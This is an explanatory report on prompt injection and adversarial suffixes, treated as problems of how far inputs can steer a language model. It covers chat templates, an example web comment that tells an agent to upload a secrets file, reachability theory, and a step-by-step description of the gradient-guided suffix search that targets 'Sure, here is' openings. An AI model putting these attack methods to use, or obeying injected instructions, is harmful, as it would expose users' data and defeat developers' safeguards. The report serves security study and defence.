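# Prompt injection and adversarial suffixes as control problems: how inputs override a language model's intended behaviour

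## Who writes the input to a language model, and what an attacker can change

A language model is a program that continues text. Companies build chat assistants, coding tools and other products on these models by placing instructions before whatever the user types, and they train the models to refuse some requests. Prompt injection and adversarial suffixes are two ways to override those instructions and refusals through the input alone. A prompt injection is an instruction placed in a model's input by someone without the authority to give it. An adversarial suffix is a string, usually found by automated search, that an attacker appends to a request to change the model's behaviour.

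Prompt injection and adversarial suffixes are control problems in the engineering sense. Control theory studies how far the inputs to a system can steer its output, and this report uses "control" in that sense, not to mean human oversight of AI. How far an attacker can steer a language model depends first on what the input contains and who writes each part.

### Tokens, probabilities and the context

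Before the model receives any text, a program called a tokeniser cuts it into tokens (words, pieces of words, punctuation marks) and replaces each one with its number in a fixed vocabulary. In his series of posts *Prompt injection*, Willison (2025) stresses that instructions, quotation marks and quoted text all reach the model as one list of integers.

From that list, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. After the words "The Titanic sank in the year", a good model puts most of the probability on "1912". The surrounding software picks one token, adds it to the end of the list and runs the model again. A reply of 200 tokens takes 200 runs.

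Greedy decoding picks the most probable token every time, so the same input always gives the same reply. Random decoding draws each token according to the probabilities, usually after a temperature setting has sharpened or flattened them. As Bhargava, Looi and colleagues point out in *What's the Magic Word?* (2023), greedy decoding is the limiting case in which the temperature falls to zero. An attacker therefore gains nothing by retrying a failed input under greedy decoding, but under random decoding an input that failed nine times may succeed on the tenth.

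The context is all the tokens the model has as input at a given moment, and the context window is the largest number of tokens it can take in at once. The context is the model's only record of a conversation, because its weights are numbers that were fixed in training. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the context as one continuous stream that holds system instructions, user queries, retrieved pages and the model's own reasoning. If someone deletes a turn from the stream, the model replies as if that exchange never happened, and if someone rewrites one of the model's earlier answers, the model continues from the rewritten version.

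### How a chat becomes one sequence

Users of a chat product see separate messages, but the model receives them as one sequence. The software stores each message with a role and its content, and a chat template joins the messages together. The common roles are system (standing instructions from whoever built the application), user, and assistant (the model's own replies). *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, which maintains a widely used library for running open models, explains that the template inserts marker tokens to show where each message begins and who is speaking. Each model learns a particular set of markers in training. For example, two chat models built from the same base model, Mistral-7B, use different markers, and either would perform much worse with the other's. The template usually ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. Without it, the model may continue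 the user's message instead of replying.

Roles began as labels that users typed themselves. Ye and colleagues recall that around 2020, people who wanted an answer from GPT-3 typed "User:" before their question and "Assistant:" after it. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 only to continue text, and the labels worked because its training text included dialogues in that form. With ChatGPT, the provider's software began inserting role markers. Later systems added one role for the model's private reasoning and another for tool results, the text returned when the model runs a search, opens a file or fetches a web page.

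An agent is a model that acts through tools in a loop, reading each result before it takes the next step. The table shows a simplified agent context, adapted from a test by Ye and colleagues in which an agent with access to a file of secrets has to summarise a web page. In this version, the attacker can post a comment on the page but has no account with the company and no access to the user's computer.

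| Order | Span of the context | Author | Can the attacker write it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | System prompt: help with coding tasks, keep credentials private | Application developer | No |
| 2 | Request: summarise the page at this address | User | No |
| 3 | Reasoning, then a call to the web tool | Model | No |
| 4 | Tool result, first part: the article | Owner of the site | No |
| 5 | **Tool result, second part: a reader's comment telling the agent to upload the secrets file** | **Attacker** | **Yes** |
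| 6 | Marker that opens the agent's next turn | Provider's software | No |

The role markers wrap rows 4 and 5 together as a tool result, and nothing in the template separates the article from the comment. Both are untrusted content, meaning text that may come from an attacker. The attacker does not write row 3 or the model's output after row 6, but may influence that output. If the agent obeys the comment, its next step is added to the context it continues from.

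Providers of hosted products protect the markers, so a user who types one normally can't get it to the model intact. Ye and colleagues give the example of Claude, where the model may receive the typed marker as several ordinary tokens. Someone who runs an open model on his own machine doesn't face this restriction, because he applies the template himself. Hugging Face's library even lets him write the opening words of the assistant's reply and have the model continue from there. He can therefore change the input in every row of the table.

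### What the model ought to do with its input

Whether an input counts as an attack depends on what the model should have done. Intended behaviour here means that the model follows the instructions of the application's developer and its user, and refuses what the company that made it trained it to refuse. OpenAI (2025) combines the same two parts in its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. They should obey developers and users except where an instruction falls into specific categories that require a refusal or a safer form of answer.

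Instructions can also conflict. OpenAI resolves conflicts with a "chain of command", which gives each instruction a level of authority based on its source. Ye and colleagues describe current practice as a ranking in which system prompts outrank user messages, and the model should use tool results as information without obeying instructions in them. Under that ranking, the comment in row 5 has no authority, so the agent should either summarise it with the rest of the page or leave it out.

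### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is an input that a user writes to get a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse, so the attacker is the user and the target is the developer. In a prompt injection, the attacker targets an application and the people who rely on it. Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", complained in March 2024 that people kept using it to mean jailbreaking. By his test, an attack is a prompt injection only if software concatenates trusted and untrusted text.

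*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) expresses the same idea as a formula. An application joins a prompt *p*, which describes a task, to data *d* and runs the model on the result. An injection is a *d* that makes the model depart from the task in *p*. This definition excludes data that is merely false. A fake review praising a bad kettle may lead a shopping agent to make a poor purchase, but the agent is still doing its task. The distinction matters less for studying control, since both false data and injections can steer the output. *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026), an article in the marketing trade press, reports a test in which researchers changed only one product's image on a shopping page, and the rate at which agents selected that product rose from 10% to 76.67%.

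Injection is direct when the attacker types the instruction into the application. In Willison's example, the user of a translation tool tells it to stop translating and talk like a pirate, which overrides the developer's instructions. Injection is indirect when the instruction is in content that the model reads for someone else, as in row 5. The user is then a victim and may never see the instruction. Indirect injection can also happen without an attacker. In June 2024 a developer gave a chatbot the documentation for one of Willison's programs and asked it the meaning of life. The chatbot replied as a witty gerbil because the release notes contained a sample instruction to pretend to be one.

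Prompt injection and jailbreaking can overlap. Willison notes that many chat products keep some of their safety rules in the system prompt. A user who overrides that prompt has carried out both attacks at once. Jacob and colleagues treat the goals of the two attacks as unrelated, whereas OpenAI traces both requests for disallowed content and injected commands to a model following the wrong instruction. The two positions are compatible because OpenAI is describing the model's failure rather than the attacker's goal.

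The distinction between jailbreaks and prompt injection matters most when choosing a defence. A request for a napalm recipe is objectionable whoever sends it. A request to find the latest sales figures and forward them to an outside address is ordinary if it comes from the user but a theft if it comes from an incoming email, so a detector trained only to recognise jailbreaks has no basis for blocking it. Willison also considered injection far more serious, because jailbreaks mostly produced embarrassing screenshots. That part of his argument is weaker now, because it depended on how little a model in 2024 could add to what a criminal could already find elsewhere.

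### What the attacker knows, and how often he may try

Attackers differ in what they can observe. An attacker with white-box access, such as anyone who downloads an open model, has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which indicate how changes at each position in the input would make a chosen output more probable. An attacker with black-box access, such as a customer of a hosted product, can only send inputs and see the outputs.

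Black-box attackers differ in how often they can query a system and how much of its response they can see. Ye and colleagues tested attacks without access to the model's weights and allowed only one submission for each. Willison describes a 2025 study by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere in which an attacking model could query the defended system over 32 sessions of five rounds each, adjusting its approach to the responses. Gradient methods were the least effective automated attacks in that study, so white-box access is not always a bigger advantage than repeated queries. The attacker in row 5 may have less information than any of these. He often cannot see the system prompt, the user's request or the agent's reply, and learns that the attack worked only if he receives the stolen file. He can improve his odds by building a similar agent and practising on it.

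Researchers summarise the outcome as an attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the attack achieves its stated goal. Interpreting the rate requires knowing the goal and the number of attempts. In the web-page test, Ye and colleagues ran 100 attacks and counted a success only when the agent uploaded the file to a remote server. Ordinary injections, written as fake user commands, succeeded in 0–2% of cases on every model except gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, where they succeeded in 26%. Rijo cites a benchmark from Meta in which simple hand-written injections "partially" succeeded in up to 86% of cases. The two sets of results cannot be compared directly, because an agent that started the attacker's task and then stopped would count towards Meta's figure but not towards Ye and colleagues'.

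Repeated attempts quickly raise an attacker's chance of success. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of *n* tries succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a rate of 2% per try, ten tries give about 18% and a hundred give about 87%. Real attempts are not independent. A model that resists one wording will often resist its close variants, so the formula can overstate the attacker's chance of success. It can also understate that chance, because an attacker may learn from each failure. Even so, a rate of 2% should concern a company whose agent reads thousands of pages a day.

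### Where the problem came from

The idea of flipping a neural network's output with a small, deliberate change to its input comes from image recognition. From 2013 on, researchers found that they could make a classifier mislabel a photograph by changing its pixels too slightly for a person to notice. These altered inputs became known as adversarial examples. Later work on text introduced methods such as "universal triggers", short token sequences that pushed a language model towards a chosen prediction whatever passage they were added to.

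Once models could follow instructions, attackers could write their attacks in plain English. According to Rijo, the company Preamble privately reported the weakness to OpenAI on 3 May 2022 under the name "command injection". On 11 September the data scientist Riley Goodside published a prompt in which he told GPT-3 to translate a sentence into French. The sentence was an instruction to ignore that direction and output a taunt. GPT-3 output the taunt, and did so again after Goodside added a warning that the text might contain tricks.

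The next day, Willison (2022) named the problem "prompt injection", after SQL injection, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. In SQL injection, a program pastes a visitor's text into a database command, and the database executes any commands the text contains. Programmers prevent this by sending the command and the data separately. Willison hoped for a similar interface to language models, but one OpenAI model already accepted an instruction and an input as separate parameters and still followed commands in the input. By April 2023, he thought this separation would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, with current architectures.

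Two papers from 2023 shaped later research. In February, Kai Greshake and five co-authors showed that instructions planted in retrieved content could compromise applications the attacker had never interacted with directly. In July, Andy Zou and colleagues drew on earlier work on adversarial examples to publish an automated method for finding suffixes that made chat models comply with many different requests they would otherwise refuse.

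### The control question

With both Greshake's web page and Zou's suffix, the attacker controls only part of the context. The part the attacker cannot change is the imposed state, and the tokens the attacker can choose are the control input. In the table, the imposed state is everything except row 5. When an ordinary customer jailbreaks a model, the imposed state is the system prompt and the template, and the control input is the entire user message. In a suffix attack, the harmful request is also fixed, and only the string after it varies.

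Let *k* be the number of tokens in the control input. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, *k* = 10 already allows 10⁵⁰ different strings, so nobody can find out what a model will do by trying them all. Bhargava and colleagues use the control-theory term "reachable set" for the outputs that some permitted string can produce from a fixed context. For the agent in the table, the set reachable from the attacker's span includes a faithful summary and may include an upload of the secrets file.

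## Treating a language model as a system to be steered: reachable outputs and controllability

Whether the agent's reachable set includes the upload depends on how the system's inputs, outputs and steps are defined. Control theorists start with these definitions, and researchers have now set them out for language models. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) surveys work connecting the two fields. Engineers use language models to help design controllers for machines, developers use ideas from control theory to steer models away from unwanted outputs, and researchers analyse the models as dynamical systems, whose state changes over time according to a rule. The same mathematics applies whoever chooses the input, including an attacker who steers a model towards a harmful output.

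### State, input, transition and readout

Bhargava and colleagues start from the state, which is everything that determines what the system can do next. For a language model, the state is the sequence of tokens so far, and time advances by one with each new token. At each step, whoever holds the control input writes either a token or nothing. The transition map adds the written token to the end of the sequence or, if there is none, adds a token that the model generates. The readout map returns the last *r* tokens as the output.

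Suppose the imposed state is "The Titanic sank in the year" and nobody adds any tokens. The model generates one token, and with *r* = 1 the readout returns "1912". The control question is whether someone who may add a few tokens, but not change those six words, can make the readout return "1913" or "banana".

A language model differs from the systems that engineers usually study. An aeroplane's state is a fixed list of quantities, such as height and speed, that vary continuously while the pilot and the air act on them together. A language model's state is discrete and grows with every step, as the control input and the model take turns adding tokens to it. An attacker's tokens therefore stay in the state, and the model takes them as input each time it generates a new token.

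The definition also lets whoever controls the input decide when to stop writing and have the model generate. Bhargava and colleagues concede that this may not hold for someone using an existing product. An attacker who posts a comment on a web page writes once, in one place, with imposed text before and after it. The framework can accommodate this attacker because it leaves the order of control input and imposed state as a design choice.

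### Reachable outputs and *k*-ε controllability

An output *y* is reachable from an imposed state *x*₀ if some control input makes the readout return *y*. Bhargava and colleagues exclude the trivial case in which the attacker writes *y* himself. They also check the output immediately after the control input and the imposed state end, so a harmful sentence that appears only after two paragraphs of harmless text does not count. If the attacker may use at most *k* tokens, the set of reachable outputs never shrinks as *k* rises, because every string available at *k* = 4 is still available at *k* = 10.

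"What's the Magic Word?" defines a model as output-controllable if every possible output sequence is reachable from every possible imposed state. For short control inputs, counting shows that no model can meet this standard. Falcon-7b, one of the models tested in the paper, has a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, which gives about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ strings of ten tokens. Under greedy decoding, each string produces one output. There are 65,536 times as many possible outputs of eleven tokens, so ten control tokens can reach at most about one in 65,000 of them. This limit gives a defender little protection, because the attacker needs only one harmful output and the counting argument does not identify which outputs are out of reach.

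Bhargava and colleagues therefore propose a measure that researchers can estimate from a dataset of pairs, each consisting of an imposed state and a target output. A model is *k*-ε controllable on that dataset if the share of pairs whose target is unreachable with *k* or fewer control tokens is at most ε. For example, if three targets in a hundred are unreachable with any control input of up to ten tokens, the model is 10-0.03 controllable on that dataset. The figure depends heavily on how the researcher chose the targets, so the same model may score far worse on a different dataset.

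All of this assumes greedy decoding. Under ordinary random decoding, the model gives nearly every token at least a tiny probability, so nearly every output is strictly reachable even without an attacker. The definition then needs a threshold, such as "reachable with probability above 1%", to distinguish safe systems from dangerous ones.

### Meaningful sentences or any string at all

The earlier paper *Taming AI Bots* (Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues, 2023) does use such a threshold. It calls a model controllable if, for every meaningful sentence, some starting input leads the model to that sentence with probability close to one. Meaningful sentences are those that anyone could assemble by cutting, joining and completing segments of text from the internet. They include lies and bad arguments but not random strings of tokens. The paper restricts the definition this way because almost all possible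 token sequences are gibberish, which a well-trained model almost never produces.

Soatto and colleagues conclude that a well-trained chatbot is controllable within the space of meanings, so a skilled adversary could steer it anywhere in that space. They base this on two proofs about how the next token depends on the context. First, if a user can set the last few tokens of the conversation to anything, then for each possible next token, some choice of earlier context must produce it. Second, a user can have this control if varying one particular token in the context, with everything else fixed, yields each possible next token exactly once.

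If that last condition is read as a claim about tokens, it fails for any model that answers "1912" both to "The Titanic sank in the year" and to "Yes, Titanic sank in the year". Soatto and colleagues postulate a similar one-to-one correspondence between meanings, which they call "the most fragile element of our analysis". They do not test it on real models, explaining that a proper test would need experiments on a scale that is not yet feasible. Their experiments instead examined whether models can judge the meaning of complete sentences. The conclusion that chatbots are controllable therefore depends on an untested postulate.

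Bhargava and colleagues object to limiting the analysis to meaningful sentences. This excludes unusual inputs and outputs, which they think makes the results hard to use in practice. They point to a remark by Soatto and colleagues that a bot fed gibberish operates outside its training distribution, where nobody can predict its reachable set.

For security, the objection holds for inputs. Automated searches often produce suffixes that look like gibberish, and a theory restricted to meaningful text excludes those attacks. The restriction makes more sense for outputs, because a recipe for a weapon or a command that uploads a file has to be meaningful to do any harm. A model of the attacker should therefore allow any string as input and cover the meaningful, harmful outputs he can reach. Either theory covers plain-English injections, like the comment on the web page.

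### A limit for one layer of self-attention

One successful input proves that an output is reachable, but proving that an output is unreachable requires an argument that covers every possible input. Bhargava and colleagues give such an argument for a single layer of self-attention. Most current language models are transformers, which represent each token as a vector and pass these vectors through a stack of layers. Self-attention is the part of a layer where the vectors exchange information. Each position forms a query vector and compares it with a key vector from every token in the context, which gives each token a score. The position then averages the tokens' value vectors, weighting a token with score *s* in proportion to *e*ˢ.

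Take one imposed position, and let *g* be the total of *e*ˢ over the imposed tokens and *w* the same total over the control tokens. The output at that position is

(*g* · **I** + *w* · **C**) / (*g* + *w*)

where **I** is the output that the imposed tokens would give on their own, and **C** is the weighted average of the control tokens' values. Now pick a target output. **I** usually has a part that points in the target's direction and a part at right angles to it, called the orthogonal part. To hit the target, **C** has to cancel the orthogonal part completely. The attacker's means of doing this are limited, because each control token adds at most *e*ᵅ to *w*, where α is the highest score it can obtain, and **C** cannot be longer than the longest value vector that a control token can have.

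These limits give the self-attention control theorem. The target is unreachable with *k* control tokens if, at any imposed position, the orthogonal part of **I** is longer than *k* times γ, where γ is an upper limit on how much of the orthogonal part each control token can cancel. The table gives the definition of γ and an invented worked example. A matrix's largest singular value is the greatest factor by which it can stretch a vector.

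| Quantity | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| σ₁, σ₂, σ₃ | Largest singular values of the matrices that produce queries, keys and values | 1 each |
| *U*, *X* | Length of the longest control vector and of the longest imposed vector | 1 each |
| *d* | Number of entries in a key vector | 64 |
| α = σ₁σ₂*UX*/√*d* | Upper limit on the score between an imposed position and a control token | 0.125 |
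| *g* | Total of *e*ˢ over the imposed tokens | 10 |
| γ = *e*ᵅσ₃*U*/*g* | Upper limit on what each control token can cancel | about 0.113 |

Suppose the orthogonal part has length 0.5. Four control tokens can cancel at most 4 × 0.113, or about 0.45, so no input of up to four tokens reaches the target. Five tokens could cancel up to about 0.57, so the theorem no longer rules out reaching the target, but it may still be unreachable with any number of tokens.

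A larger *g* makes γ smaller, so the theorem rules out more targets when the imposed tokens attract more attention. Bhargava and colleagues suggest in an appendix that a larger *g* may make outputs easier to reach, but their inequality indicates the opposite.

The theorem gives no guarantee that a short system prompt will withstand a long message. In the example, **I** has length at most 1, and nine control tokens raise the limit to 1.02, so the theorem no longer excludes any target. In general, if control vectors can be as long as imposed ones, *g* is at most *e*ᵅ times the number of imposed tokens, and the theorem excludes no target once the attacker has as many tokens as the imposed state. A customer who types 500 words after a 100-word system prompt is well past that point.

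The bound can also be useless for much shorter inputs, because the lengths of the vectors appear in an exponent. If the control and imposed vectors in the example were ten times as long, α would rise from 0.125 to 12.5 and *e*ᵅ to about 268,000. With *g* still at 10, γ would also be about 268,000, although the length of **I** could be at most 10. A single control token would then be enough to make the theorem inconclusive. Real scores seldom approach their upper limit, and Bhargava and colleagues note that the bound is loose when a few singular values are much larger than the rest.

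A real model also has many layers, with other operations between them. From the second layer on, vectors at imposed positions may carry information from the control tokens, so they are no longer fixed as the theorem requires. Extending the result to several layers is an open problem. The theorem also concerns vectors, and nobody has a list of the vectors that lead to harmful text.

The order of the tokens also matters. The theorem has no causal mask, which in text-generating transformers limits each position to attending to itself and earlier positions. In the proof, the control tokens come first and every imposed position can attend to them. With a causal mask, an attacker's suffix leaves the vectors of the tokens before it unchanged in every layer. It affects only later positions, starting with the marker that opens the assistant's turn and continuing through every token the model generates.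 The inequality therefore applies only at positions after the suffix, where the model generates its reply.

### How far ten tokens steered three models

Bhargava and colleagues also measured reachability by experiment, using text from the public Wikitext dataset and three open models, Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b, which have about 7 or 40 billion parameters. In the main test, each imposed state was 8 to 32 tokens long. The researchers placed the control input in front of it and tried to make a single target token the model's most probable next token. They started with one control token and allowed more, up to ten, whenever the search failed. For the shortest inputs, they tried every token in the vocabulary at one position after another. For longer ones, they used greedy coordinate gradient, a search guided by the model's gradients.

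The table shows the share of targets for which they found a working input of at most ten tokens.

| Target token | Pairs tested | Falcon-7b | Llama-7b | Falcon-40b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true next token in the passage | 5,000 (500 for Falcon-40b) | 97.2% | 98.6% | 97.0% |
| Each of the model's 75 most probable next tokens | 1,875 (750 for Falcon-40b) | 89.4% | 85.5% | 85.7% |
| A token drawn uniformly, from the most to the least probable | 616 | 46.4% | Not tested | Not tested |

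The first row is the easiest test because the models were trained to predict tokens like these. The pairs in the second row are less varied than you might expect from their number, because the 1,875 pairs came from only 25 passages and the 750 from only 10.

The third row matters most for security. Some of the least probable tokens became the most probable after the researchers added four control tokens or fewer. Among the targets they reached, a token's original rank hardly predicted how many control tokens were needed to reach it. So a developer can't conclude that an output is hard to reach just because the model almost never produces it in ordinary use.

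As *k* grew, each extra token also cut the unreached share by about the same fraction. Bhargava and colleagues do not claim that this pattern continues beyond the lengths they tried.

These percentages are lower bounds on what an attacker could reach, because a better search might succeed where this one failed. Anyone can confirm a success by running the string that the search found, but a failed search has examined only a minute fraction of the roughly 10⁴⁸ possible inputs. Some of the 53.6% of uniformly drawn targets that the search missed may be reachable with ten tokens, and more may be reachable with twenty.

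The table does not show how often attacks on current products would succeed. All three models are older base models, trained to continue text, so there were no trained refusals to overcome. The targets were single tokens, whereas a command that uploads a file needs many tokens in the right order. Longer targets could be harder to reach, because the input has to steer every step, or easier, because a model that has begun a command tends to finish it. Bhargava and colleagues left longer outputs, chat and tool use to later work. Their results do show that very short inputs can have very large effects, even on tokens that a model would otherwise almost never choose.

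### Estimating reachable outputs by sampling

A gradient search requires the model's weights, but the method in *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) needs only inputs and outputs. It replaces the exact text of a reply with a measurement, such as its length or a formality score, and divides the possible values into *N* bins. The tester chooses a distribution of inputs, draws from it at random, runs the model on each input and records which bins the replies fall into.

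Their first theorem gives the number of samples *m* that this requires. Consider a bin that a random input hits with probability at least *p*. All *m* samples miss it with probability at most (1 − *p*)ᵐ. There are at most *N* such bins, so the chance of missing any of them is at most *N*(1 − *p*)ᵐ. To keep that chance at or below δ, the tester needs

*m* ≥ log(δ/*N*) / log(1 − *p*)

and the theorem also requires at least *N* samples. With ten bins and *p* = δ = 0.05, the formula gives 103.3, so 104 samples are enough. The tester can then be 95% confident of having found every bin that at least one random input in twenty would hit. The result holds for any model, because the derivation uses nothing about how the model works.

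To estimate controllability, Cheng and colleagues repeat the procedure from many randomly chosen starting states and keep the bins that appear every time. The risk that at least one estimate is incomplete grows with the number of states. With 57 starting states, each tested at 95% confidence, the guarantee that all 57 estimates are complete would be only about 5%. Each estimate therefore has to be much stricter than the final guarantee, and the published software sets the confidence levels automatically.

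The models did worse on simple tasks than the results for Falcon and Llama might suggest. In one test, Cheng and colleagues asked three small chat models for text at a given level of formality and told them after each reply whether it was too formal or too informal. Without worked examples in the first prompt, none covered the full range of formality within five turns. With five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered it, but SmolLM3-3B did not. In one conversation, Qwen3-4B was asked for a formality of 96.31%. It scored between 99.6% and 99.8% four times in a row, despite being told each time that its text was too formal, and then repeated an earlier sentence.

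The results varied by task in ways that were hard to predict. Gemma3-4B did well on formality but could not reliably produce both even and odd numbers on request. When asked for sentences with a particular average word length, Gemma3-4B covered 61% of the range, SmolLM3-3B 18% and Qwen3-4B 7%. Larger models in the Qwen family generally covered more than smaller ones.

Cheng and colleagues call controllability fragile, while Bhargava and colleagues stress how much a few tokens can do. These findings are compatible because the two studies allowed different inputs. Cheng and colleagues drew requests from fixed templates in ordinary English, whereas Bhargava and colleagues searched through arbitrary strings for one that worked. Cheng and colleagues also checked by hand that some prompts produce text at the extremes of the formality scale, so failing to get a given formality by asking for it did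 not mean that the output was unreachable. An attacker needs only one string that works, even if no user would ever type it, whereas a user needs a request that works reliably.

For the same reason, the method can't certify that a system is secure. Cheng and colleagues suggest that testers could divide outputs into two bins, safe and unsafe, to keep the number of samples down. With *p* = δ = 0.05, the formula gives 72 samples. If one random input in a thousand leads to an unsafe output, all 72 replies will be safe about 93% of the time, and the tester will report an empty unsafe bin. The test supports only the claim that unsafe outputs are rare when inputs come from the chosen distribution. Cheng and colleagues make the stronger claim that outputs missing from the estimate are unreachable with high probability, but their definition discards any bin that random inputs hit with probability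 below *p*.

Attackers look for the inputs that such a test discards. A smaller *p* helps against accidents, but not much against deliberate search. About 3.7 million samples would cover unsafe outputs that occur once in a million random inputs. But even if 10²⁰ of the 10⁵⁰ possible ten-token strings caused an upload, a uniformly random string would cause one with probability 10⁻³⁰, too rarely for any tester to detect by sampling. An attacker guided by gradients or the model's replies does not draw strings uniformly and may find one that works within hours.

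A tester could instead draw inputs from a known attack method, but the guarantee would then cover only that method. Cheng and colleagues name reachable sets under adversarial inputs as a possible future use. As they acknowledge, the guarantee does not transfer to a different distribution of inputs, so it would not cover a new attack.

### The defender's problem

Most control engineers want a system to be controllable, but the developer of a language model wants only the right people to be able to control it. A user should be able to get a summary of a page, but a stranger who comments on that page should not be able to get the user's files. The same output can be right or wrong depending on who asked for it, as with the forwarded sales figures, so a list of forbidden outputs is not enough to define security.

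Let *A* be the set of strings the attacker can write, and let *H*(*x*₀) be the set of outputs that would be harmful given the imposed state *x*₀, which includes the user's request. The system is secure if, for every *x*₀, no string in *A* leads to an output in *H*(*x*₀). A model that refuses everything would meet this condition, so the developer must also require that, for every legitimate task, the user has some way of asking that produces the wanted output whatever the attacker writes elsewhere in the context. Under random decoding, both conditions need a probability threshold, and the threshold for harm must be low enough to withstand repeated attempts.

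Soatto and colleagues describe a related contest between an adversary and a designer. The adversary chooses inputs to bring a chatbot to a toxic output in as few turns as possible. The designer uses a separate control input, such as a hidden reminder to be nice, to delay that output as long as possible while changing harmless replies as little as possible. The researchers compare such safeguards to a robot planning a path around obstacles, but they do not expect a computable solution for current chatbots without strong simplifying assumptions. Even a perfect solution could leave the toxic output reachable for an adversary with enough turns, because the designer only maximises the delay.

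A defender has to rule out every string in *A*, because an attacker needs only one that works. When *A* contains 10⁵⁰ strings or more, no number of failed attacks can show that every string fails, so the defender needs a proof. Certified filters provide one for limited kinds of input, but impossibility theorems rule one out for some designs. The defender can also make *A* smaller. For example, the software in front of a shopping agent might remove the text of each review and pass on only a rating from one to five stars. A reviewer then has five possible control inputs, and the developer can try them all for any given imposed state.

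## How adversarial suffixes are found

Random sampling almost never finds the rare strings that lead to a forbidden output, so an attacker needs a search that shows whether each change is an improvement. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes such a search, used against chat models that refuse harmful requests. The search changes only the suffix and uses the model's gradients, so it needs white-box access.

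### Why the target is the opening of a reply

The search needs a single number to reduce, called the loss. Zou and colleagues chose an opening that agrees to the request, such as "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request, and measured how improbable that opening was. If the opening consists of the tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₘ, the loss for a suffix *s* is

*L*(*s*) = −[log *p*(*y*₁) + log *p*(*y*₂) + … + log *p*(*y*ₘ)]

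Each *p* is the probability the model gives to that token after the imposed state, the suffix and the earlier tokens of the opening. Suppose an opening has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. The model produces the whole opening with probability 0.36, and the loss is about 1.02. If the first probability were 0.001, as it might be in a model trained to refuse, the loss would be about 7.24. A loss of zero would mean the model was certain to produce this opening.

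Zou and colleagues used the opening of a compliant answer as the target, rather than the full text of a harmful one. They expected that a model that began by agreeing would go on to answer, since its own opening is part of the context for every later token. A full answer would fit only one request, and even for that request the model may be more likely to give a different answer from the one the attacker wrote down. The target begins with "Sure" and then repeats the request, because a suffix could make "Sure" alone more probable without producing anything harmful, for example by telling the model to forget the request and tell a joke.

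The opening is still only a proxy for what the attacker wants, and a search can satisfy a proxy in useless ways. Geiping, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything*, tried a different proxy by searching for inputs that made a list of common refusal phrases improbable. Llama-2 still refused, but in mock-Shakespearean English that used none of the listed phrases. A low loss therefore does not prove that an attack succeeded. Zou and colleagues counted a success only when the reply made a reasonable attempt at the request.

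### One step of the search

The search method is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), which Bhargava and colleagues also used for their longer control inputs. A coordinate is one position in the suffix. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 20-token suffix has about 640,000 possible single-token swaps. Running the model on all of them would identify the best swap, but would take far too much computation for one step.

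The gradient gives a rough estimate of how every possible swap would affect the loss, all at once. To compute it, the software writes each token as a one-hot vector, a list with a 1 at the token's own number and a 0 everywhere else. Multiplying this list by the model's embedding matrix gives the same vector as looking the token up in a table. *ADAPT* (2026) explains that the multiplication has a gradient, unlike the lookup. The gradient contains one number for every vocabulary token at every position, which indicates how the loss would change if a small amount of that token could be mixed in. The estimated effect of a swap is the new token's number minus the old token's.

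Each step then runs as follows:

1. Compute these numbers for the current suffix.
2. At each position, shortlist the tokens with the largest estimated fall in loss.
3. Create a batch of candidate suffixes. For each one, pick a position at random and replace its token with a random choice from that position's shortlist.
4. Run the model on every candidate, calculate the exact losses, and move to the candidate with the lowest.

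The gradient determines only the shortlist of candidate swaps, and the exact loss determines which one to make. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) therefore keeps the other steps the same but replaces the gradient with a prediction that takes less compute.

The attacker must also turn the finished suffix into text, because a hosted product accepts text, not token numbers. The product's tokeniser may then split the text into different tokens from the ones the search chose. Geiping and colleagues, following Zou and colleagues, made this mismatch less common by using mostly tokens made of ordinary keyboard characters.

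### A worked example with three words

Suppose the suffix has two positions, and each must hold "apple", "river" or "lamp". The target is a reply that opens with "Hello". This invented model represents the three words by the numbers 0, 1 and 3. If *a* is the number in the first position and *b* the number in the second, the loss is

*L* = 0.1 + (*a* − 1)² + 0.2(*b* − 3)²

The search starts from "apple apple", so *a* and *b* are both 0 and the loss is 2.9. At that point the loss falls at a rate of 2 as *a* increases and 1.2 as *b* increases. Multiplying each rate by the size of the jump gives the estimates in the table.

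| Swap | Estimated change in loss | Estimated loss | Exact loss | Probability of "Hello" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 5.5% |
| First word to "river" | −2.0 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 15% |
| First word to "lamp" | −6.0 | −3.1 | 5.9 | 0.3% |
| Second word to "river" | −1.2 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 15% |
| Second word to "lamp" | −3.6 | −0.7 | 1.1 | 33% |

A shortlist of one word per position contains "lamp" for both positions. The swap in the first position looks better by the gradient, but the exact calculation shows that it would make "Hello" much less likely, so the search moves to "apple lamp". Two of the estimated losses are also below zero, which is impossible because it would mean a probability above 100%.

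The estimates are wrong because a gradient measures the slope at the current point, while a swap jumps to a different word. The loss falls as *a* starts to rise from 0, but it reaches its lowest point at 1 and is higher at 3 than it was at the start. An attacker can change a pixel in an image slightly and check the slope again, but text has nothing between "apple" and "lamp". *GlitchMiner* (2024) notes that the estimate is most accurate close to the current token, and that GCG compensates by testing large batches of candidates.

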